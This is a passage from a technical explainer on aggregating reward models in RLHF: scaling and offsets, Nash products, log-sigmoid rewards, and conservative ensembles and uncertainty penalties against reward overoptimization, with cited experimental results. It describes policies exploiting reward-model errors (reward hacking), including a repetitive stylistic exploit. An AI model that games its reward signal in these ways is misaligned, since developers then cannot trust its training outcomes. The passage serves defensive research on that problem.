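The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so offsets never change the choice. The factors aᵢ act as weights. In the two-group example above, the plain mean gives the consistent group four times the influence of the other, although both groups care equally.

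The Nash product is scale invariant because rescaling multiplies every response's product by the same factor, a₁ × … × aₙ. An offset is different. With two reward models and an offset b on the second,

r₁(r₂ + b) = r₁r₂ + b·r₁

Raising the second model's scores therefore gives the first model more weight. The minimum is sensitive to both changes, because either one can alter which model gives the lowest score.

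The table shows this for the three responses from the previous section. Each cell lists the values for A, B and C, followed by the choice.

| Rule | Original: (10, 1), (4, 4), (7, 3) | Second model plus 5: (10, 6), (4, 9), (7, 8) | Second model times 4: (10, 4), (4, 16), (7, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5, 4, 5: A | 8, 6.5, 7.5: A | 7, 10, 9.5: B |
| Minimum | 1, 4, 3: B | 6, 4, 7: C | 4, 4, 7: C |
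| Nash product | 10, 16, 21: C | 60, 36, 56: A | 40, 64, 84: C |

Adding 5 to all of the second model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but the response with the highest minimum score changes from B to C, and the one with the highest Nash product changes from C to A. The uncertainty-weighted score is also affected, because an offset between two ensemble members counts as disagreement. With λ = 0.1, its top response changes from C to A.

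Rules that combine expected rewards need less information about offsets than rules that combine scores for each response. Averaging a model's scores over prompts also averages its offsets, so the maxmin objective needs only one correction per group, while the per-response minimum needs one per group for every prompt.

### Standardizing the scores

One remedy is to subtract each model's average score μᵢ and divide by its standard deviation σᵢ:

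(rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

If the three responses in the example are the calibration set, the standardized scores are about (1.22, −1.34) for A, (−1.22, 1.07) for B and (0, 0.27) for C. These scores are the same in all three columns of the table, and C now has both the highest mean and the highest minimum. The Nash product doesn't work with these scores because some are negative.

The choice of responses used to compute μᵢ and σᵢ matters. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a separate set that plays no part in training, the search for high-scoring responses or the final evaluation. According to *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), recomputing the statistics during training can make the updates oscillate, because the policy changes quickly at first and the mean and variance swing with it. The Quark method freezes both statistics on a reference set. It also clips the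 standardized scores to a fixed range, so the policy gains nothing by raising a score past the upper limit.

Other methods standardize rewards within the batch of responses that GRPO samples for each prompt. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total, so a reward with a large variance can dominate the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalizes each reward before adding them, and includes a proof that shifting any reward or multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

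*GDPO* (2026) also normalizes each reward before adding them, in its case to preserve differences that GRPO loses by normalizing the total. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses to a prompt, one of which fails both tests. If the other response passes one test, the totals are 1 and 0; if it passes both, they are 2 and 0. GRPO normalizes the totals to +1 and −1 in both cases. Normalizing each reward first gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second, so the better response is reinforced more strongly when it passes both tests. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch, which keeps their size from growing with the number of rewards.

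Standardizing assumes that one standard deviation is worth the same in every model. This is reasonable for ensemble members, which estimate the same quality for the same responses. For models of different groups, it amounts to deciding to give each group the same influence. If a group has only weak preferences between answers, its scores have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies those preferences. Normalizing within each prompt goes further, since two responses that differ by 0.01 points end up as far apart as two that differ by 10.

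*Plan-R1* (2025), which presents a method for trajectory planning, argues that the size of a reward sometimes encodes its priority, so dividing by the spread can distort training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalizing each reward separately still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards continue to interfere with one another.

Standardizing each reward model's scores with a single mean also leaves its offsets on individual prompts in place. A reward model may score medical answers 2 points too high and legal answers 2 points too low while its overall average is correct. If the scores are combined by taking the minimum, its score would rarely determine the result for medical answers and would often determine it for legal ones.

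### Fixing the zero for each prompt

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes C(x) exactly:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Subtracting the score of a reference response y_ref cancels the offset, which is in both terms. A score of zero now means "as good as the reference", but the spread of scores still depends on how consistent the annotators are. Subtraction also assumes that the reference is an equally fair baseline for every model. If y_ref is long, mediocre answers will score well for a group that wants short ones, because that group dislikes the reference. An error in the score of y_ref shifts the scores of all other responses to that prompt, so averaging over several references is safer than using one.

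Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero while training the reward model. They add a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², the squared sum of the scores for the chosen and rejected responses. With one comparison per prompt, changing C(x) alone can make this sum zero without altering the difference between the scores. Zero then lies halfway between the two scores. Ensemble members trained on the same pairs therefore share a common zero, but reward models for groups that compared different responses do not.

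Some reward models need no such correction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a model trained on labels for individual responses, such as "toxic" or "factually consistent", has no free offset, because each label refers to a single response rather than to a difference between two.

### Calibrating against a common target

A developer can also convert every model's scores to the same units. Afrin and Shihab recommend this when equal gaps in the raw scores don't mean equal differences in quality. They suggest isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. If experts accept 80% of the responses that one model scores at about 3, a score of 3 becomes 0.8, and the same procedure converts the other models' scores. Replacing scores with ranks also removes offsets and scales, but Afrin and Shihab warn that this doesn't justify adding the ranks. The step from first to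 second place counts the same whether the two responses are nearly identical or far apart in quality.

Calibration works best for an ensemble, whose members all estimate one quality that an expert can check, although it doesn't remove errors that all the members share. Groups with different tastes have no single correct score to calibrate against. A developer could calibrate each group's model to the share of that group's members who find a response acceptable. This would put the scores in the same units, but the developer would still have to decide whether it is fair to count 80% acceptance in one group the same as 80% in another.

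Scores can also be expressed in money. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, how much they would pay to replace one with the other. The annotators reported that each judgement took about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. For a prompt asking for common data structures, replacing a response that was only a spreadsheet error message with a good answer was worth 6.34 on their scale. Replacing a correct but chatty explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one was worth 0.13.

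A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response won. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. The result is still evidence that the amounts contain information about importance that the choices lack.

Whitfill and Slocum divide the amounts each annotator is willing to pay by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. This removes differences in overall willingness to pay, which partly reflect how rich each annotator is. The scaled amounts still show which improvements matter most to each person, but everyone gets the same total influence, so a developer can't use them to learn which group cares more. Whitfill and Slocum treat the problem as learning a single developer's preferences, where the division loses nothing.

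### Choosing a disagreement point

Rescaling a group's rewards doesn't change which policy maximizes Nash welfare over expected rewards, so developers only need to choose a zero point for each group, called the disagreement point. If they take it from the same reward model, for instance as group i's expected reward under the reference policy, the offset cancels too. Changing the scores to aᵢrᵢ + Cᵢ(x) turns the gain vᵢ − dᵢ into aᵢ(vᵢ − dᵢ), and the factor aᵢ doesn't affect the choice. The offsets also cancel in the minimum of these gains, but the minimum still depends on the scales.

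Choosing the point from which gains are measured remains a value judgement. In the example, measuring the second group's gains from 2 instead of 0 gives B a product of 8 and C a product of 7, so B is chosen instead of C. Using the reference policy means measuring gains from the status quo. A refusal is closer to the failed negotiation in Nash's theory, since it is what everyone gets if no answer is acceptable. But with a refusal as the baseline, a group that wants the model to refuse certain requests would start with a high score on those prompts and have little to gain.

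Zhong and colleagues instead add the same constant, C₀, to every group's scores. In their model, the original scores lie between −BL and BL, where B and L are assumed limits on the model's parameters and on its inputs, so any C₀ above BL keeps every gain positive. But a large constant makes the Nash product behave much like a sum, so a developer who sets B and L high to be safe will weaken the protection for groups with low scores.

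Exponentiating the scores makes them all positive, but it also makes the Nash rule equivalent to averaging. Lambert gives the original form of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response with score r has a positive strength eʳ. Multiplying the strengths from several models gives e^(r₁ + … + rₙ), which ranks responses exactly as the mean score does.

Negative gains make the product misleading. With a disagreement point of 5 for both groups, the gains are (5, −4) for A, (−1, −1) for B and (2, −2) for C. The products are −20, 1 and −4, so the rule picks B, the only response that leaves both groups worse off than the disagreement point. The logarithmic form avoids this mistake only because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

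Bargaining theory excludes such outcomes because nobody would agree to them, but training can't always exclude them. If the disagreement point is the reference policy, every gain is zero when training begins, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A developer could replace any gain below a small ε with ε, but the logarithm would then be flat below ε, and a group that is already losing would have no influence on training. The group keeps its influence under the linear penalty that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use below their threshold.

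### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation that accepts any score, positive or negative. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a reference response, and define the goal of fine-tuning as a policy

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is the reference policy restricted to its good responses, in the sense of a conditional probability. The exact solution of ordinary fine-tuning multiplies π_ref by exp(u/β) for a reward u. The two match if u is the logarithm of P(good), and the Bradley-Terry model gives that probability as σ(r − r_ref). The reward is therefore

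u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Subtracting r_ref(x) removes the arbitrary offset. The function is almost a straight line far below the reference and flattens towards zero above it. Raising the score from 3 points below the reference to the reference adds 2.36 to the reward, while raising it another 3 points adds only 0.64.

The transformation reduces how strongly the policy favours small improvements to good answers. Suppose annotators would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart.

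To combine several rewards, they add the transformed scores. Writing pᵢ for the probability that the response beats the reference under reward model i,

Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref) = Σ log pᵢ = log(p₁ × … × pₙ)

The sum is highest where the product of the probabilities is highest. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and response, this product is the probability that the response is good in every respect. A response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has the same total raw score as one with 0.45 and 0.99. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the transformation favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

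This is a Nash product for each response, with the probability of beating the reference as the gain and zero probability as the disagreement point, so the gain is never negative. Wang and colleagues wanted responses that satisfy several properties, not a compromise between groups, but the formula can also be naturally interpreted in terms of groups. If developers drew one annotator at random from each group, the product would be the probability that all of them prefer the response to the reference.

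The rule differs from Nash welfare over expected rewards in two ways. It applies to each response separately, so a good answer on one prompt can't offset a bad answer on another as easily. It also isn't scale invariant. With reference scores of 5 and 2, the products for A, B and C are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.64. If the second model's scores, including its reference score, are multiplied by 4, C still has the highest product, but A's falls to 0.02. Differences in annotators' consistency therefore still affect the result.

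The independence assumption is hard to defend for an ensemble. If five members estimate the same quality and agree perfectly, they would give 5 log p instead of log p, which has the same effect as dividing β by five. The policy would move further from the reference without any new evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum on Anthropic's public comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property and fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO for 20,000 steps, repeating this with different KL penalties. They also tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 191. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of the raw scores, trying helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best, which was 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.6 for PPO.

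To set the reference scores, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained models to predict the mean and spread of the scores. For best-of-n, they used the median as the reference for both properties. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, because with a higher reference, training keeps improving that property for longer before the curve flattens.

A response won if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the reference policy's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference policy itself would win 25% of the time if the two scores were unrelated. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum at every level of KL divergence. Because the policy had hardly begun to exploit the reward models at low divergence, Wang and colleagues attribute the lead there to the requirement that both scores be good. The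 gap widened at high divergence, where the weighted sum's results got worse. At a divergence of about 14, the weighted sum's responses often had one high score and one low score, while the transformed sum's were more balanced.

The win criterion suits the method because the transformed sum rewards beating a reference on both properties. In the best-of-n test, that reference was the same median that defined a win. The larger reward model was also trained on the same comparisons as the two smaller ones, so it may have had some of the same faults. However, in separate tests on one property at a time, the transformed reward also did better when a prompted PaLM 2 model was the judge.

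Both parts of the transformation seem necessary. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts for a plain reward. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw score. Wang and colleagues explain that zero may be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues nevertheless improved harmlessness with a fixed threshold of zero, and they consider a fixed threshold more principled and scalable than one that depends on the prompt. The two results are compatible if their reward model's offsets varied little between prompts, or if most of the improvement came from the doubled penalty for low scores. Wang and colleagues compared fixed and prompt-specific references only for helpfulness, so their test doesn't show which works better for harmlessness.

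## Using a conservative ensemble against overoptimization

An ensemble of reward models that estimate the same quality is conservative if its combined score falls when the members disagree. Using one takes five steps:

1. Fine-tune four or five reward models from the same pretrained model, on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. Give each member all the data, because members trained on less of it perform worse.
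2. Put the members' scores on a common zero.
3. Score each response with every member, and take either the lowest score or the mean minus λ times the variance.
4. Subtract a small KL penalty and train the policy with PPO. Coste and colleagues used β = 0.01, but the right value depends on the scale of the scores. Best-of-n sampling needs no penalty.
5. Track the variance among the members during training. If it climbs, the policy is moving towards responses on which they disagree.

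### Why the lowest score helps

Suppose each member's score is the true quality q plus an error, rᵢ = q + eᵢ. The lowest score is above q only if every member overestimates the response. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, five members will all overestimate one response in 32. The mean offers less protection because a 10-point overestimate by one of the five members raises it by 2 points.

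Large overestimates do the most damage because optimization selects for them. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a single reward model overestimates about 284 out of 12,500 responses by more than 2σ. For five models with independent errors, the chance that the 12,500 include even one response that all five overestimate by this much is about 1 in 13,000.

If five reward models have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest of their scores is on average 1.16σ below the mean. Subtracting the same amount from every response's score wouldn't change which response scores highest, so taking the minimum works only because σ varies between responses. If σ is 0.2 for an ordinary answer and 2 for a strange one, taking the minimum lowers the ordinary answer's score by 0.23 points on average and the strange one's by 2.3.

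The penalty in the uncertainty-weighted score grows with the square of the spread, σ. With five members and λ = 0.5, it averages 0.4σ², which is smaller than the minimum's average penalty of 1.16σ until σ reaches about 2.9. The uncertainty-weighted score therefore penalizes mild disagreement less than the minimum does, and extreme disagreement more.

These calculations assume independent errors. If all members make the same mistake, they don't disagree, and neither rule lowers the score.

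### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues tested both rules with the gold-model design. The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters from the open Pythia family. Each ensemble had five members of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. They trained one set of ensembles on the gold model's labels for 46,000 pairs of responses and another on the same data with 25% of the labels flipped. For comparison, they optimized the policy against each member alone and averaged the results.

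The best-of-n experiments used up to n = 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. With 44-million-parameter members, all three ensemble rules (the mean, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score) improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score showed no overoptimization.

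Percentage gains in a reward score are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Coste and colleagues also report how often the ensemble's response got a higher gold score than a single reward model's. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter members, the best-of-n win rates were 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the uncertainty-weighted score. The three rules performed almost equally, so most of the benefit here came from having five models.

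The choice of rule mattered more in PPO, as the win rates for the smallest and largest members show. These win rates are all for noisy labels, with λ = 0.5.

| Members | Optimization | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million parameters | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

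Penalizing disagreement added 7 to 8 points in PPO but only 2 to 4 in best-of-n. This may be because PPO can produce responses that the reference policy would almost never write, while best-of-n can only choose among the reference policy's samples.

Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization in PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a penalty 20 times larger, β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. At every penalty the researchers tried, the conservative rules did at least as well as a single model. The results also held when they flipped 35% of the labels and when they extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. However, their main PPO comparison uses the KL penalty that gave each method its best final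 gold score, and a developer couldn't choose the penalty this way without a gold score.

Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while adding a fifth member usually made little difference. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and 0.5 was best for best-of-n.

The variance among the members shows how the policy exploits a plain mean. With clean labels, the variance almost tripled during PPO when the policy was trained on the mean, but rose only slightly with the uncertainty-weighted score. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5 times under the mean and by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.1. A flat variance is weaker evidence against overoptimization when the reward penalizes variance, because the policy has learned to avoid disagreement. A reward model kept out of training would be a more independent check.

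Developers need an ensemble because they can't use validation loss to pick the best single member in advance. In one set, the member with the highest validation loss did not suffer from overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

In sample answers, the conservative ensemble removed a stylistic exploit but left factual errors in place. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated in sentence after sentence that it was a major hub. The policies trained with the conservative rules avoided this repetition, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away. The true distance is about 14 miles, and the single-model policy gave it as 10. The factual errors may have remained because none of the ensemble's small reward models could check distances.

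The experiments have three main limits. The ensemble members differed only in their random seed, so they shared a pretrained model, a dataset and probably many errors. All the models were small. Finally, the preference labels came from a synthetic gold model, with noise added by flipping labels at random. Averaging handles random noise well, but human annotators may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Coste and colleagues also left open whether ensembles help when developers keep retraining the reward models on new human feedback.

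### Cheaper ways to measure uncertainty

Using several reward models takes more time and memory than using one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested this with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. An ensemble of four took 4 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for a single model, and took 4.04 times as long to score a batch of responses. All members must also fit in memory while the policy trains.

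Sharing most of the network among ensemble members saves memory. Members can have a common backbone and differ only in the final layer, which outputs the score. Alternatively, each can have its own adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original network stays frozen. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Fu and Xue cite a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of final layers. That is plausible, since members that differ only in the final layer use the same features and can only weight them differently.

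A single reward model can also provide an estimate of its own uncertainty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use its last-layer embedding e(x, y), the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the score. The uncertainty is

U(x, y) = b √(e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y)), where M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

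The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, b sets the size of the confidence interval, and the small term λI keeps M invertible. (This λ is unrelated to the weight on the variance.) U is small if the embedding resembles many in the training data and large if it points in a direction that the data rarely covers. Developers can calculate M⁻¹ once, and each estimate then takes very little compute.

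Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. U rose as the gap between the two models' scores widened. The variance of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, together about as large as the 7-billion-parameter one, followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries of Reddit posts, and using five of them didn't help.

They then trained policies on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare the answers. The policy trained with U as the penalty on each response beat the one trained with the three-member ensemble by 39.5% to 31% on Anthropic's dialogue data and by 64% to 26% on the summaries. The rest were mostly ties. The comparison holds the total number of parameters fixed, so it doesn't show that U would beat three reward models of 7 billion parameters each.

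Another option is to merge the ensemble into one model. WARM does this by averaging the weights of separately trained reward models, so scoring takes no longer than with a single reward model. Fu and Xue's UMM-RM instead creates the ensemble within one network. It copies the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts" and trains them on preference data. During training, one expert is active for every token, and a router chooses two, four or six of the others. A weighted average then merges the experts into an ordinary reward model. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but the merged model scored responses just as fast.

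In PPO, the versions with four or six routed experts generally had higher gold scores than WARM and four-member ensembles combined by any of the three rules. Their gold scores still peaked and then fell, so they didn't eliminate overoptimization. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the six-expert version won more often than it lost.

| Policy trained on | UMM-RM wins | Ties | UMM-RM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
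| One ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted score | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The mean came closest to UMM-RM. The minimum lost to UMM-RM by 17 points, slightly more than a single reward model did. This compares the ensemble rules only indirectly, but it gives no sign that the more conservative rule helped.

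### The cost of too much caution

A conservative rule can reject a good answer because it is unusual. Suppose five ensemble members score a new kind of answer at 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2, and all score a routine answer at 3. The new answer has the higher mean, 4.8, but its minimum is only 2, so the routine answer wins under the minimum. Under the uncertainty-weighted score, the new answer wins when λ is below about 0.6. A policy trained on the minimum may therefore learn little beyond what the annotators have already seen.

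Adding members to the ensemble makes the minimum more conservative. With independent normal errors, the minimum is on average 0.85σ below the mean for three members, 1.16σ for five and 1.87σ for twenty. How conservative the uncertainty-weighted score is depends mainly on λ, which developers can set separately from the size of the ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues argue that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic, because it amounts to assuming a different faulty reward model for every response, and no single reward model could be wrong in all these ways at once. Their method, AdvPO, finds the one set of final-layer weights, within a confidence region, that gives the policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference answers. It then trains the policy against those weights. They prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately.

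AdvPO beat the three-member ensemble by 43% to 30.5% on dialogues and by 77% to 20% on summaries. It beat an ensemble of five LoRA adapters by wider margins, 65.5% to 19% and 84% to 16%. Part of the advantage came from the reference answers. On summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18%, but only by 55% to 39% when PPO also used reference answers.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change what the worst case measures. Standard distributionally robust optimization (DRO) maximizes the policy's reward under the worst plausible reward function. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), minimizes regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the most that any policy could earn under the same reward function. For one prompt, the objectives are

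- DRO: maximize over π the minimum over s of Σ πᵢsᵢ
- DRRO: minimize over π the maximum over s of (maxᵢ sᵢ − Σ πᵢsᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the probability of response i, and s is any set of scores whose total absolute difference from the reward model's scores is at most δ. The "Wasserstein" in the title refers to a distance between probability distributions. The theory allows for uncertainty over distributions of reward functions, but Wang and colleagues prove that only each distribution's average matters.

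Suppose a reward model gives response A 3 points and response B 2 points, and δ = 2. Despite A's higher score, the best policy under DRO picks each response half the time, which guarantees 1.5 points. Always picking A would guarantee only 1 point.

DRRO picks A 75% of the time. This policy earns 4.25 if A is really worth 5, and 3.25 if B is really worth 4. Both are 0.75 less than the best possible. An even split can fall short by as much as 1.5, and always choosing A by as much as 1. The DRRO policy hedges against error but still favours the higher-ranked response. As δ shrinks, it moves towards always choosing the top response, and as δ grows, towards an even split.

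The worst-case regret also has an exact formula, where r̂ᵢ is the reward model's score for response i:

δ + maxᵢ(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ

The middle term is largest for a response with a high score that the policy rarely gives. Raising that response's probability reduces the regret, so the practical algorithm uses GRPO-style training with a reward bonus for such responses and no explicit KL penalty. The highest gold reward during training was 1.43 for DRRO, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for DRO. DRO, which guards against the worst absolute reward, therefore did worse than GRPO and PPO, which have no such protection. These are peak values, which a developer could reach only by knowing when to stop training, and none comes from an ensemble.

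### Penalizing or discounting unreliable scores

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unfamiliar responses in best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The predictions tend to be worse on responses unlike these, so the squared prediction error serves as the uncertainty estimate. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and return the response with the highest penalized reward.

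The test used questions with checkable answers, so it didn't require a gold model. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% when the reward model alone selected the answer, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

On two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

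| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues trained the prediction network only on GSM8K, so its usefulness on the other two is encouraging. But if ignoring the reward model gives the best results, the reward model is the problem, and a conservative rule can only limit the damage. The penalty also favours familiar formats, which is useful when the right answers look alike but could be a disadvantage in tasks that reward originality. In one example, the penalty moved a wordy, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format from near the top of the reward model's ranking of 1,000 candidates to 996th.

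Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that GRPO encourages responses that score above their batch's average and discourages those below it. The most harmful error in a reward model is therefore one that puts a response on the wrong side of the average. For each response, their method, SignCert-PO, computes the smallest change to the reward model's final-layer weights that would move it to the other side:

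Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The advantage A is the response's score minus the batch average, h is the response's embedding, and h̄ is the average embedding. The method multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. Suppose ε = 0.6. A response with A = 1 whose embedding is at distance 1 from the average has Δ = 1/1 = 1, so its advantage shrinks to 0.4. A more unusual response with A = 2 at distance 4 has Δ = 2/4 = 0.5, so its advantage becomes −0.4 and training slightly discourages it, even though it scored higher.

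Ono and colleagues object that AdvPO looks for a single worst case across all responses, which in their analysis produces the same correction for reliable and unreliable scores. SignCert-PO treats each response separately. They acknowledge that this is more conservative than a shared worst case, but it mostly leaves responses with robust scores alone. SignCert-PO needs only one reward model and adds almost no computing time. It doesn't replace the KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO.

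### Results on larger models

Ono and colleagues also retested the uncertainty-weighted ensemble with policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used three members, each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable. The baseline was a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold judge preferred to a reference answer, on Reddit post summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

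| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
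| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model with all four policies. On AlpacaFarm it did better, but only because training on a single reward model made the policy worse. The ensemble prevented this damage but improved the policy little, if at all. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, so the exact margins are uncertain.

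Zhang and colleagues' results, from a policy with 7 billion parameters, support the same conclusion. They did not directly compare the ensemble with ordinary PPO, but they compared two other methods with both. AdvPO led the ensemble by 12.5 points and PPO by 11 on dialogues, and led each by 57 points on summaries. The other method, a policy trained with the penalty U on each response, led the ensemble by more than it led PPO on both datasets. By this measure, three small reward models with a variance penalty were no better than one larger model without it.

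These tests therefore don't reproduce the 2023 gains on larger models, but they aren't exact repeats. Both used three members, although Coste and colleagues had found that four work noticeably better, and both used members smaller than the single model they were compared with. In the 2023 experiments, every member was as large as the single model, so the ensemble had five times as many parameters in total. Larger members may not be enough, however. When Ono and colleagues used larger reward models in the ensemble with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the ensemble's results on summaries did not improve.

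## Finding the errors that all the reward models share

Conservative rules can't protect against a mistake that every ensemble member makes. Shared mistakes are likely when the members start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied ensemble members share fewer errors. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (base, large and XL, or roughly 0.2, 0.8 and 3 billion parameters). No run got through all of the pretraining data, so the models also saw different text. They then compared pretrain ensembles, in which each member starts from a different pretrained model, with fine-tune ensembles, in which all members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

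For two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing helpful replies in a dialogue, the reward models learned from preference comparisons. For the third, summarizing news articles, they learned to judge whether the article supports the summary.

Reward models that did equally well on data like their training data often ranked different responses highest. Given 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two XL models with different pretraining ranked the same summary highest 26% of the time, and two with the same pretraining did so 43% of the time. Two random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

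The next table gives results for best-of-n sampling with XL members, choosing from 64 summaries or 32 replies per prompt. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the chosen response higher than one from the reference policy.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tune | Summaries, pretrain | Replies, fine-tune | Replies, pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
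| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

A single XL reward model scored 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on replies. An ensemble that averaged its members' rewards beat the single model on summaries by 2.0 points, and by 4.7 points when the members had different pretraining. The choice of aggregation rule mattered less. The mean did best except on summaries with the smallest members, where the two conservative rules were slightly ahead.

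Overoptimization appeared with reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further from the reference than best-of-n does. The table below shows T5-XXL's average score for replies from policies trained against base-size reward models, at two KL penalty weights.

| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
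| Fine-tune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
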